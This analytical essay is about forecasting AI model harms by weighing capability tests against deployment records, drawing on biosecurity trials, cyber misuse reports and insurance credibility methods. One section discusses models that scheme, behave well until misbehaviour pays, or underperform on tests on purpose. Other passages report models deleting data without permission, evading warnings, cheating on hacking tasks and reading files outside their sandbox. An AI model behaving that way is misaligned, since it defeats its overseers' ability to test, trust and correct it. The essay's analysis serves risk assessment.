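In July, OpenAI used this method to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 in its staff's coding work. Monitoring of staff use showed increases similar in size to those forecast. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the forecast did not depend only on GPT-5.5's record.

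For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about 53% fewer serious flags than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Conventional tests showed larger improvements. In one, the share of runs in which the model tried to get around a warning fell from 64% to 19%. In another, which tempted the model to cheat on very difficult hacking problems, attacks on the forbidden target fell from 55.4% to zero. All three results suggest that Astra is better behaved, but the two conventional tests use unusual situations, while the simulated tasks come from ordinary staff work. The 53% is therefore the more natural starting point for forecasting how much misbehaviour will fall in that work.

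## Dangerous capabilities, where the record says little

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts because the faults they predicted turned up in ordinary conversations. Nobody can do the same for a biological attack carried out with a model's help, since there may never have been one. A clean record, by the rule of three, only limits how common such a harm can be. The case for relying on dangerous-capability evaluations instead runs as follows:

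1. Severe harm is rare, even when a model has the capability to enable it.
2. A year without such harm is therefore almost as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one.
3. Evaluators can tell the two kinds of model apart by testing them.
4. A model that lacks the capability cannot enable the harm.
5. Tests therefore add more to the track record here than they do for common outcomes.

### A clean year and a negative test

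Suppose a forecaster thinks a model is equally likely to have a dangerous capability or to lack it. If the model has it, severe harm has a 2% chance of surfacing within a year. If not, the chance is 0.1%. To update the belief, the forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is in each case:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if capable) / (chance of the evidence if not)

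The chance of a clean year is 98% if the model is capable and 99.9% if it isn't. The ratio is .98 / .999, or .981, so even odds that the model is capable become .981 to 1, a probability of 49.5%.

Now suppose a test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. A model that has the capability has a 20% chance of testing negative, compared with 90% for a model that doesn't. The ratio is 0.22, so a negative result lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 18%. It would take about 78 clean years of deployment to lower it that far.

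| Evidence | Probability that the model is capable (%) | Chance of severe harm next year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 1.05 |
| One clean year | 49.5 | 1.04 |
| Negative test | 18.2 | 0.45 |
| Negative test and one clean year | 17.9 | 0.44 |
| Positive test | 88.9 | 1.79 |
| One year with severe harm | 95.2 | 1.91 |

The deployment record is highly informative only if the harm happens, which is too late for the victims. The table also shows that even a positive test is weak evidence that harm will follow, because somebody still has to want to cause it, get past the safeguards and succeed at everything the model can't do for them.

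These results depend on the assumed 2% annual chance that a capable model contributes to severe harm. If that chance were 30%, one year without such harm would lower the probability that the model is capable to 41%, and five would lower it to 14%. But few models stay in service for five years. The test's 80% and 10% are also invented, and nobody knows the figures for any real biology test.

### Near misses and blocked attempts

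A deployment record can include near misses as well as catastrophes. Police may catch a plotter whose instructions from a model would have worked, or a developer may find the conversations first. Suppose a near miss has a 60% chance of surfacing within a year if the model is capable and a 10% chance if it isn't. A year without one then has a likelihood ratio of .4 / .9, which lowers the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 31%. That is much more informative than a year without a catastrophe, but less informative than the test.

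Developers have begun to publish evidence of this kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Some of the work involved changes that could make viruses more dangerous. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

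These cases are good evidence that people with laboratories and training want a model's help with such work, but much weaker evidence of whether the help would make a weapon possible. In one case, safeguards confined a researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates gave mainly clerical help. A blocked request reveals even less about capability, because the model never answered it. A developer could learn more by turning that request into a realistic test. The developer would give it to the model in a closed setting, without safeguards, and ask specialists to judge the answer.

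### Written biology tests and work in a laboratory

A more serious objection to the claim that tests can separate dangerous models from harmless ones is that written tests may greatly overstate how much a model helps in practice. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 43.8% on the 322 laboratory questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average about 22%. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists.

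People also answer such questions much better with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results.

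*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a subsequent trial of whether this advantage carries over to physical work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a post by one of the researchers. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and let the other 77 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory methods.

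The five tasks, which used a harmless virus, represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| | With AI (%) | Internet only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: rates the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4 | 18.8 |
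| Core tasks: rates forecasters predicted | 27.0 | 12.0 |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Growing cells: actual result | 68.8 | 55.3 |

Four people completed the core tasks with AI and five without it. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have seriously hindered people or helped them considerably. The difference in growing cells just missed statistical significance (p = .059), although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

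Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just below the bottom of the range for written and computer-based work. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but they used several of the same models.

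So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Someone who thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double those odds or make no difference should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 30% after seeing four successes with AI and five without. The trial is better evidence against the very large effects that the written results might suggest.

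The forecasts in the table came from a companion survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with outstanding forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The respondents expected AI to more than double the success rate. Benchmark scores were public by then, but they evidently didn't prevent well-informed people from overestimating what novices would achieve.

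There are two main explanations for the gap. One is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The other is bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that the accuracy of such advice had risen by 2026. Better answers will help only a little if practical skill was the main obstacle, but if wrong answers were a large part of the problem, the trial probably underestimates what a novice could do with a current model.

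Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out some obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks, but a real group might have more time, more skill or better tools.

A written test that overstates practical help can still help rule out danger. Suppose 95% of the models that could really help a novice pass it, but so do 60% of those that couldn't. If the probability of a dangerous capability was 50% before the test, passing raises it to only 61%, while failing lowers it to 11%. But strong models no longer fail. Anthropic believes its evaluations clearly placed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can't give the same assurance for its current models. *Harmonizing AI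 Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly finds that models now help so much with biological information that tests of that help have reached their ceiling, while the models' effect on a whole project remains low and uncertain.

Laboratory trials would be more informative at this stage, but they are slow. Reflection, an AI developer, describes a quicker alternative in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Experts wrote 14 criteria for marking the plans. Reflection acknowledges that nobody tested whether the plans would work, and that the exercise didn't measure laboratory skill or access to materials. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

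### Skilled users and combinations of models

Almost by definition, a model can't enable a harm without the necessary capability. But evaluators have to decide which capability to test, and a model that barely helps a novice may greatly help someone else. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The scientists in Anthropic's cases had far more training than that. A trial with novices can't rule out that a model helps people with more training.

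*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that only Anthropic runs trials with experts, and that outsiders can't replicate them because there is no standard procedure. Outside forecasters therefore have to take the most relevant results largely on trust.

People can also combine models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), malicious users typically pair AI with ordinary tools such as websites, and some use different models for different parts of an operation. Models that each pass their own safety test could still give dangerous help in combination. Zhang and colleagues let participants use several models together, and developers could do the same in their tests. All this is a reason to test more widely, but it doesn't make a clean record any more informative.

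### Where misuse leaves a record

Cybercrime is common enough for developers to observe it directly. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% used AI to write offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* explains that the analysis included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. The true number of offenders was therefore higher.

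Tests of the strongest models over roughly the same period drew attention to a different skill, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at this. But in its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic argues that the greater danger is the speed and scale at which attackers can now carry out every stage of an operation. In most of the cyber operations the report describes, AI directed the work or carried it out, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material. Individuals ran campaigns against many victims, which would have required a skilled team a year earlier.

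The tests and the record therefore agree on the general direction, since models became better at hacking and criminals did more with them. But a forecaster who had only the test results on unknown flaws could have missed how much attackers would gain from automating familiar work, which the record showed. A test of whether a model can run a whole operation against a practice network would probably have been a better guide, just as a work sample is usually closer to the job than a test of one skill.

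Misuse reports can't show how quickly the problem is growing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that malicious users were mostly using AI to make their existing methods more efficient, not building new ones around it. Anthropic's account a year later is more alarming. The difference may be due to better models or to the choice of cases, since Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones. Neither company reports how many attempts it failed to detect.

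For ordinary cybercrime, then, tests are mainly useful for a new model that criminals haven't yet used. The argument for tests applies to rare harms, not to every subject that sounds dangerous. These records include no attack that cut off a whole country's electricity, just as they include no engineered pandemic, and hundreds of cases of theft and extortion are only indirect evidence about the risk of such an attack.

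### Accurate tests that look wrong

Anthropic's cyber misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. Someone who compared these models' test scores with their recorded misuse would find less recorded misuse on the more capable ones, and might conclude that the tests were worthless or even misleading.

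A better explanation is that Anthropic acted on the test results. It put stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos because of what they could do, and restricted access to Mythos. Both models were also newer, so criminals had less time to misuse them. The safeguards made the weaker models' records look worse by confining the researcher to two of them. That activity counts against those two models and not against the stronger ones the researcher might have preferred.

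Doctors face the same problem with scores that predict illness. Suppose a score identifies 100 patients with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 900 with a 5% risk. Doctors give the high-risk group a treatment that prevents 90% of their heart attacks. Three of the 100 then have one (3%), compared with 45 of the 900 (5%). The score was accurate, and doctors prevented about 27 heart attacks by acting on it, but a researcher who looked only at the outcomes would think that a high score was a sign of good health.

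Medical researchers can avoid this problem by studying patients from before doctors began to use the score, or by comparing treated and untreated patients with similar scores. AI developers have few models to compare, and no responsible developer would remove the safeguards from a random half of its most dangerous models. Users can remove many of the safeguards from models with downloadable weights, but developers don't see how people use copies on their own machines, so these models don't provide the missing comparison.

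False alarms are just as hard to identify. When a model gets an alarming score, the developer adds safeguards. If no catastrophe follows, either the safeguards prevented one or the model was harmless and they inconvenienced thousands of biologists unnecessarily. The developer can't tell which from the record, so people can cite it to argue for either looser or tighter safeguards.

But safeguards probably don't explain the whole absence of harm. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. Either the information was not enough to cause severe harm, or hardly anyone with access to it was trying to. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation.

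The most promising way to measure validity is to use an outcome that comes before an attack, is safe to observe and hasn't been affected by safeguards. Hong and colleagues did this by switching off the classifiers and using a harmless virus. If evaluators repeated the trial with each new generation of models, they could check whether higher written scores went with more success in the laboratory. A trial of one generation can show that scores and results diverge, but it can't give a validity coefficient. Even a good coefficient would only describe how well written scores predict laboratory success, and whether that success would carry over to an actual attack would remain a matter of judgement.

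### Models that behave well until misbehaving pays

People can misuse a model, but a model with harmful aims of its own raises a further problem, because it might behave well in order to be trusted. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that good behaviour in a controlled environment is "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike". In other words, a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any aim has a reason to cooperate until people can no longer stop it. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating a "treacherous turn".

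Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies the idea to current training methods. Carlsmith calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, and puts the chance of this at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues coherent goals and understands how its developers are training it. The main argument for expecting scheming is that many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while fewer would make it perform well for innocent reasons. But scheming also requires extra reasoning that could worsen performance in training, and it may not protect the model's goals.

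If a schemer sees no good opportunity to misbehave, its record will look like that of a well-intentioned model. Suppose a schemer has a 99.9% chance of a spotless year because it is careful, and a well-intentioned model has a 99% chance because it occasionally blunders. A spotless year would then raise a forecaster's probability that the model is scheming from 25% to 25.2%. Other figures would also change the forecast little, as long as both kinds of model were very likely to behave well.

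Tests of behavioural tendencies share this weakness if the model recognises them as tests. Carlsmith discusses a partial remedy, the "honest test", in which evaluators give a model a real incentive to reveal its goals. This should work fairly well on a model whose only goal is a high reward in the current task, since evaluators can offer one. It is less reliable with a schemer, because evaluators don't know its goals and it may expect to gain more by waiting.

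Capability tests are less exposed to this problem, since a model that can't do serious damage is safe whatever its aims. But they depend on the model trying its best. If deliberate failure reduced the earlier test's detection rate from 80% to 40%, a negative result would lower the probability of a dangerous capability from 50% to 40%, rather than to 18%.

Test results can differ from real behaviour without any elaborate plan. Muehlhauser recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Ofria tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones, but the organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and replicate quickly outside it. Making the test conditions resemble normal ones helped but didn't solve the problem. Ofria finally solved it by measuring replication in the main population, in effect using the organisms'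 track record. This worked because the organisms could gain only by replicating there, where Ofria could see it. If a model were waiting for one rare opportunity, its track record would show no such evidence beforehand.

Critics think this line of argument could justify suspicion without evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Millions of people use AI models every day in situations absent from the training data, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting. Barnett and colleagues ask what would count against the theory if this good behaviour doesn't. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone, an idea nobody takes seriously without specific evidence.

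Evidence that is equally likely under two theories can't support one over the other, so believers in scheming need independent reasons for their starting probability. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* attacks one such reason, the claim that more goals lead to scheming than to innocent good performance. By the same reasoning, neural networks should memorise their training data and fail on anything new, because far more possible networks do that than generalise. In practice, networks usually generalise well. This is a strong objection to treating a count of possible goals as a probability, but it doesn't answer the narrower point that, if a schemer did exist, its good behaviour would tell us little.

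Barnett and colleagues' better argument is that AI develops gradually. Models will pass through a stage when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, which should let people notice and correct problems. Clumsy schemers would presumably make mistakes during that stage. If there were a 50% chance that schemers would have given themselves away by now, the absence of any such case would lower Carlsmith's 25% estimate to about 14%. The record is therefore evidence, but only to the extent that the theory predicts early mistakes. The theory's defenders should say how many they expect, and when.

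They would also have to agree on what counts as one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares work on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that both rely on anecdotes and readily attribute human traits to their subjects. When a near-final Anthropic model read files outside its closed environment, for example, it might have been pursuing a hidden aim or just finishing its task carelessly. A forecaster could find plenty of evidence of scheming in such incidents, or none, depending on how they classify them.

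## How to weight the two sources

Insurers have long combined a forecast with a growing record, using weights from credibility theory. For a new customer, they know only the average claims of similar people, but after some years they also have the customer's own claims. *Credibility*, a textbook chapter on the subject, says that Mowbray asked in 1914 how large a record must be before an insurer can rely on it alone. In 1918 Whitney considered smaller records and argued that fairness required weighing collective experience against the individual's.

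### The credibility formula

The estimate is an average of the rate in the record and the forecast:

estimate = Z × (rate in the record) + (1 − Z) × (forecast)

Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the amount of use observed so far, and k is the amount of use that would be as informative as the forecast. When n equals k, the track record and the forecast get equal weight.

Suppose a developer uses tests of a new model to forecast 20 faults per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one answer by the model. The developer gives this forecast as much weight as 50,000 turns of deployment data. In deployment, the model commits 50 faults per 100,000 turns.

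| Turns observed | Faults observed | Weight on the forecast (%) | Estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 83 | 25 |
| 50,000 | 25 | 50 | 35 |
| 400,000 | 200 | 11 | 47 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 5 | 49 |

*Experience Rating and Credibility* (Bühlmann, 1967) shows how this method relates to Bayesian estimation, which updates a prior belief as evidence arrives. In the Bayesian form, the developer starts as if it had already watched the model for 50,000 turns and seen 10 faults, which matches the forecast rate of 20 per 100,000. After 10,000 real turns with 5 faults, the total is 15 faults in 60,000 turns, or 25 per 100,000. After a million real turns with 500 faults, it is 510 in 1,050,000, or about 49 per 100,000.

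The calculation also gives a range for the true rate. In the standard version, which uses a gamma distribution, the original forecast implies a 95% chance that the rate is between about 10 and 34 faults per 100,000 turns. Under that forecast, the chance of five or more faults in the first 10,000 turns is about 7%, so a developer who sees that many should be slightly surprised but not abandon the forecast. After a million turns, the range is about 44 to 53, entirely above the original one, so the forecast was too confident and the developer should give its next one a smaller k.

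The forecast and the record must count the same thing. If the tests detect every lie but the monitoring system catches only half of those told in deployment, the estimate will move towards half the true rate as the record grows.

### What a forecast is worth

A developer can set k by checking how accurate its earlier forecasts were. If they were typically off by a proportion e, a new forecast carries about as much weight as 1/e² faults. That is 10 faults for an error of 32%, as in the example, and 4 for an error of 50%. Dividing the number of faults by the forecast rate converts it into turns.

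OpenAI's simulated forecasts for GPT-5.4 had a median error of 1.47-fold, which gives such a forecast the weight of about three observed faults (k ≈ 3). At a forecast rate of 20 faults per 100,000 turns, that is equivalent to 15,000 turns of deployment instead of 50,000. Five faults in the first 10,000 turns would then raise the estimate to 32 per 100,000 instead of 25. This value of k relies on a single release, but it suggests that for any fault that common, a busy product's own record should outweigh such a forecast almost immediately.

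A rough value of k is often good enough. *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* (Mahler, 1986) examines the effect of getting k wrong. In the example, the estimate after 10,000 turns is 29 if k is halved to 25,000 and 23 if it is doubled to 100,000. After a million turns, the estimates are 49 and 47. For actuaries who prefer to trust a record completely once it reaches a set size, Mahler's rule of thumb is a size of about eight times k. Here that is 400,000 turns, at which point the formula still gives the forecast 11% of the weight.

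When a harm is rare, it takes far more use to observe the same number of cases. If a forecast of one case in ten million conversations is given the weight of three observed cases, it counts as much as a record of 30 million conversations. A million conversations without a case would then lower the estimate by only 3%, and it would take 30 million to halve it. But few forecasts of rare harm are reliable enough to count as three cases. If the true rate could easily be ten times higher or lower, the forecast should count as about half a case, or 5 million conversations. Even a forecast based on a poor test can therefore keep most of the weight, because the deployment record contains so little evidence.

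### Discounting the predecessor's record

A forecaster can include the predecessor's record by counting each old observation as a fraction d of a new one. Statisticians call this a power prior. The estimate becomes

(forecast faults + d × old faults + new faults) / (k + d × old turns + new turns)

Suppose the predecessor had 400 faults in a million turns, or 40 per 100,000. The test-based forecast for its successor is still 20 per 100,000, and it gets the same weight as 50,000 turns of deployment data.

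| Fraction d | Old turns counted | Estimate at release | Estimate after 5 faults in 10,000 new turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 23 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 30 | 32 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 39 | 39 |

Counting the predecessor's record in full would make both the benchmark and the new model's first weeks of deployment almost irrelevant. Counting a fixed fraction of it has a similar problem. At 5%, a billion turns from the predecessor would count as 50 million, although the extra data doesn't show how the new model differs.

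The fraction should therefore shrink as the old record grows. If fault rates typically change by a proportion c from one version to the next, and the old record contains x faults, a suitable fraction is

d = 1 / (1 + c²·x)

If c is 50%, a record with 40 faults is weighted at 9% and one with 400 faults at 1%. Each then counts as about four faults, the maximum for any predecessor's record when rates change that much. The old rates differed from GPT-5.4's actual rates by a median factor of 1.53, which lowers the maximum to between two and three faults. On that evidence, a very large record of the old model and a good simulation of the new one deserve about the same weight.

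A developer with several past releases can also estimate the weight directly. *A Graphical Illustration of Experience Rating Credibilities* (1998) uses simulated insurance data to show that the slope of a line fitted to customers' later claims, plotted against their earlier ones, estimates Z. For each successor, the developer can subtract the test-based forecast from its fault rate and from its predecessor's, then plot the first difference against the second. A slope of 0.4 would mean giving the old rate 40% of the weight and the forecast 60%. With an old rate of 40 and a forecast of 20, the estimate is 28, which corresponds to a fraction of about 3% in the table.

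This estimate will be rough because a change in training can change the rates of many faults at once. Twenty kinds of fault over three releases give 60 cases, but these may hold little more independent information than three. Simulated forecasts also start from the old model's conversations, so their errors may be related to those of the old rates. If so, treating the two as separate evidence makes the combined estimate look more certain than it is.

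Insurers meet a similar difficulty when a customer's circumstances change for good. In a report on group life insurance, the consultancy Milliman (2011) treats a permanent change in risk as a separate problem that requires different estimates. The right adjustment for an AI model depends on what changed:

- **The model.** Past releases provide some data, but a new training method or a much larger model may make them a poor guide, and the fraction is then a guess.
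- **The tools.** For an action the old model could not take, such as deleting a user's files, the fraction is zero. For faults in ordinary conversation, it may be close to one.
- **The users.** The developer should first reweight the old rates to match the new mix of requests and discount only what remains uncertain. For a group of users who have never had access before, nobody has data with which to set the fraction.

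When the fraction is a guess, the developer can repeat the calculation with several values. In the example, any fraction from 0 to 1 gives an estimate between 20 and 39, so a developer that would delay the release only above 50 doesn't need a more precise fraction.

### When equal weights are good enough

A buyer comparing many models needs to combine each model's test score and track record into one ranking. The usual method is to fit the weights to past data by regression. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected evidence that equal weights often work as well. To use equal weights, the buyer first has to put the predictors on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

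Dawes compared the two methods in four studies, testing the fitted weights on people whose data had not been used to choose them. The table gives correlations with the outcome.

| Outcome to be predicted | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 90 | 10 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 90 | 10 | .60 | .57 |
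| Later ratings by university staff | 111 | 3 | .48 | .38 |
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | .34 | .46 |

The first two rows use the same 90 students, so the table covers only three sets of data. Equal weights did better in the two small sets, and fitted weights did clearly better in the large one. Dawes concluded that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal weights. With two predictors, a test score and a track record, that means 30 to 40 models, and few buyers will have that many with comparable records.

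Equal weights work because moderate errors in the weights hardly change the ranking. Even if two predictors are unrelated, a score that counts one of them double correlates .80 with a score that counts the other double. If the predictors correlate .50, the two scores correlate .93.

Equal weighting requires each predictor to be worth including. Suppose again that the record correlates .50 with the outcome and the test .40. If they correlate .10 with each other, equal weights give a combined correlation of .607, compared with .611 for the best possible weights. If they correlate .80, equal weights give .47, which is worse than the .50 from the record alone. A buyer should therefore drop a test that mostly repeats the record before averaging the rest.

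Researchers still disagree about how widely Dawes's advice applies. Graefe, quoted in a blog post also called *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, says that choosing weights adds little when data are scarce and noisy and there are many predictors. *Simpler Isn't Better* reports that fitted weights predicted better than simple ones in realistic simulations, contrary to an influential 2004 study that Dawes co-wrote. With only a dozen models, equal weights are a sensible starting point, and the buyer can test them against fitted weights as more results arrive.

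Once a model has a long record of its own, the credibility formula is more accurate than equal weights. After a million turns in the earlier example, equal weights would give an estimate of 35 faults per 100,000, while the evidence supports an estimate of about 49.

### When the cost of a miss decides

A precaution is worth taking, on average, if the probability of harm is above

cost of the precaution / loss it would prevent

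Suppose safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent a harm that would cost $10 billion. They are worth adding if the probability of that harm is above 1 in 10,000. If the estimate is 1 in 1,000 from the track record and 1 in 200 from the tests, the developer should add the safeguards however it weights the two, because every weighted average is above that threshold.

The weights matter only when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose the estimate from the record is 1 in 100,000 and the estimate from the tests is 1 in 500. The weighted average is above the threshold if the tests get at least about 4.5% of the weight. To justify omitting the safeguards, the developer would need to give the record more than 95% of the weight, which is hard to defend when the record consists of years in which nothing happened.

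In the 1970s, Remus and Jenicke objected to judging equal weighting by correlation, which ignores how much worse some mistakes are than others. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative, such as picking the best students for a fixed number of places, and that correlation suits these choices because it reflects how well a method ranks the candidates. That reply is fair for a buyer choosing among coding assistants, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a model is safe to release, since the best of several models may still be too dangerous.

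### How much of an old record a new product may borrow

Existing regulations and company policies seldom state numerical weights, but their procedures imply them. Drug regulation is the oldest example. Before selling a new medicine, a company must normally show in clinical trials that it works and is acceptably safe, however good the record of similar medicines. A company making a generic copy can skip most of those trials if it shows that the copy has the same active ingredient and produces nearly the same levels of it in the blood. The original's record then counts almost in full.

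The EU has a comparable rule for AI in its Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, which applies to the most advanced models, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if three conditions hold. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Third, the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer then doesn't have to use independent evaluators for that risk.

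In terms of the formula, the old model's standing carries over almost completely if the benchmarks show no meaningful rise in capability. Otherwise, the developer has to make the full assessment. This is reasonable for harms that depend mainly on what a model can do. But the case for borrowing the old model's standing is weaker than the case for generic drugs, which contain the same active ingredient as the original. Two models with equal scores can behave very differently, and a developer can't report a difference it hasn't looked for. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, argues that evaluating these risks requires more than capability assessments, and proposes adding safety benchmarks as a second trigger for scrutiny.

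The reference model may not have much of a deployment record either, because the Code sets no minimum amount of monitored use. A model can qualify if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as the developer knows its characteristics well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar rule for later versions of a model. The company fully assesses a new model before its first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case for safety. To detect an increase, it considers the version's origin, its size and its results on general benchmarks.

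### Which source decides the release

Most company policies give the most weight to tests. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they set levels of dangerous capability and compare evaluation results with those levels. Under Google's policy, a model that reaches none of the levels poses an acceptable risk, regardless of earlier models' track records in deployment.

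OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more cautious about low scores. It treats the result of a one-off capability test as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may bring out more capability in real use. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, it may treat the model as having reached it, even without direct evidence. In effect, the threshold depends on how much harm a missed danger would do. OpenAI also considers what it has learned from other deployed models, and makes an overall judgement.

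Companies rely more on track records for two risks. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand as a defence against the use of AI to manipulate public opinion. Google sets one of its levels for AI research at the point where a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. It explains that criminals may try harder than its evaluators to get dangerous help from a model, but it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to speed up AI research. The performance Google sees in its own use should therefore be close to the model's maximum in that field, which is rarely true of a track record.

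Anthropic no longer fixes in advance which evaluation results will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot yet specify those evaluations in detail. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover test results, observed behaviour and safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy promises external review when a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it.

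The earlier policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it committed Anthropic to pausing if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the change broke promises people had relied on, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. Flexibility lets the company adjust when a test stops being informative, as has happened with written biology tests, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company weighed the evidence fairly or chose the weights to suit a decision it had already made. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually judge.

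Other critics think companies trust observed behaviour too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objects to OpenAI's apparent view that behavioural tests, or even the conduct of past models, could be enough to show that a model is aligned. A model that rarely took catastrophic actions might take none during testing and still take one in deployment. For that risk, the old record should get a fraction close to zero, however long it is.

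None of these policies estimates k. The Code comes closest, because it requires developers to allow a safety margin and lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things the margin should reflect. Developers could calculate that accuracy if they published numerical forecasts before each release and scored them afterwards.

### What the record can change after release

Drug trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. A serious reaction that appears in none of 3,000 trial patients could still affect one patient in 1,000. So regulators keep collecting reports after approval, and can require further studies, add warnings or withdraw a medicine. Some critics say lengthy trials deny patients useful treatments, while others say monitoring after approval is too weak because doctors and patients report only a small share of side effects.

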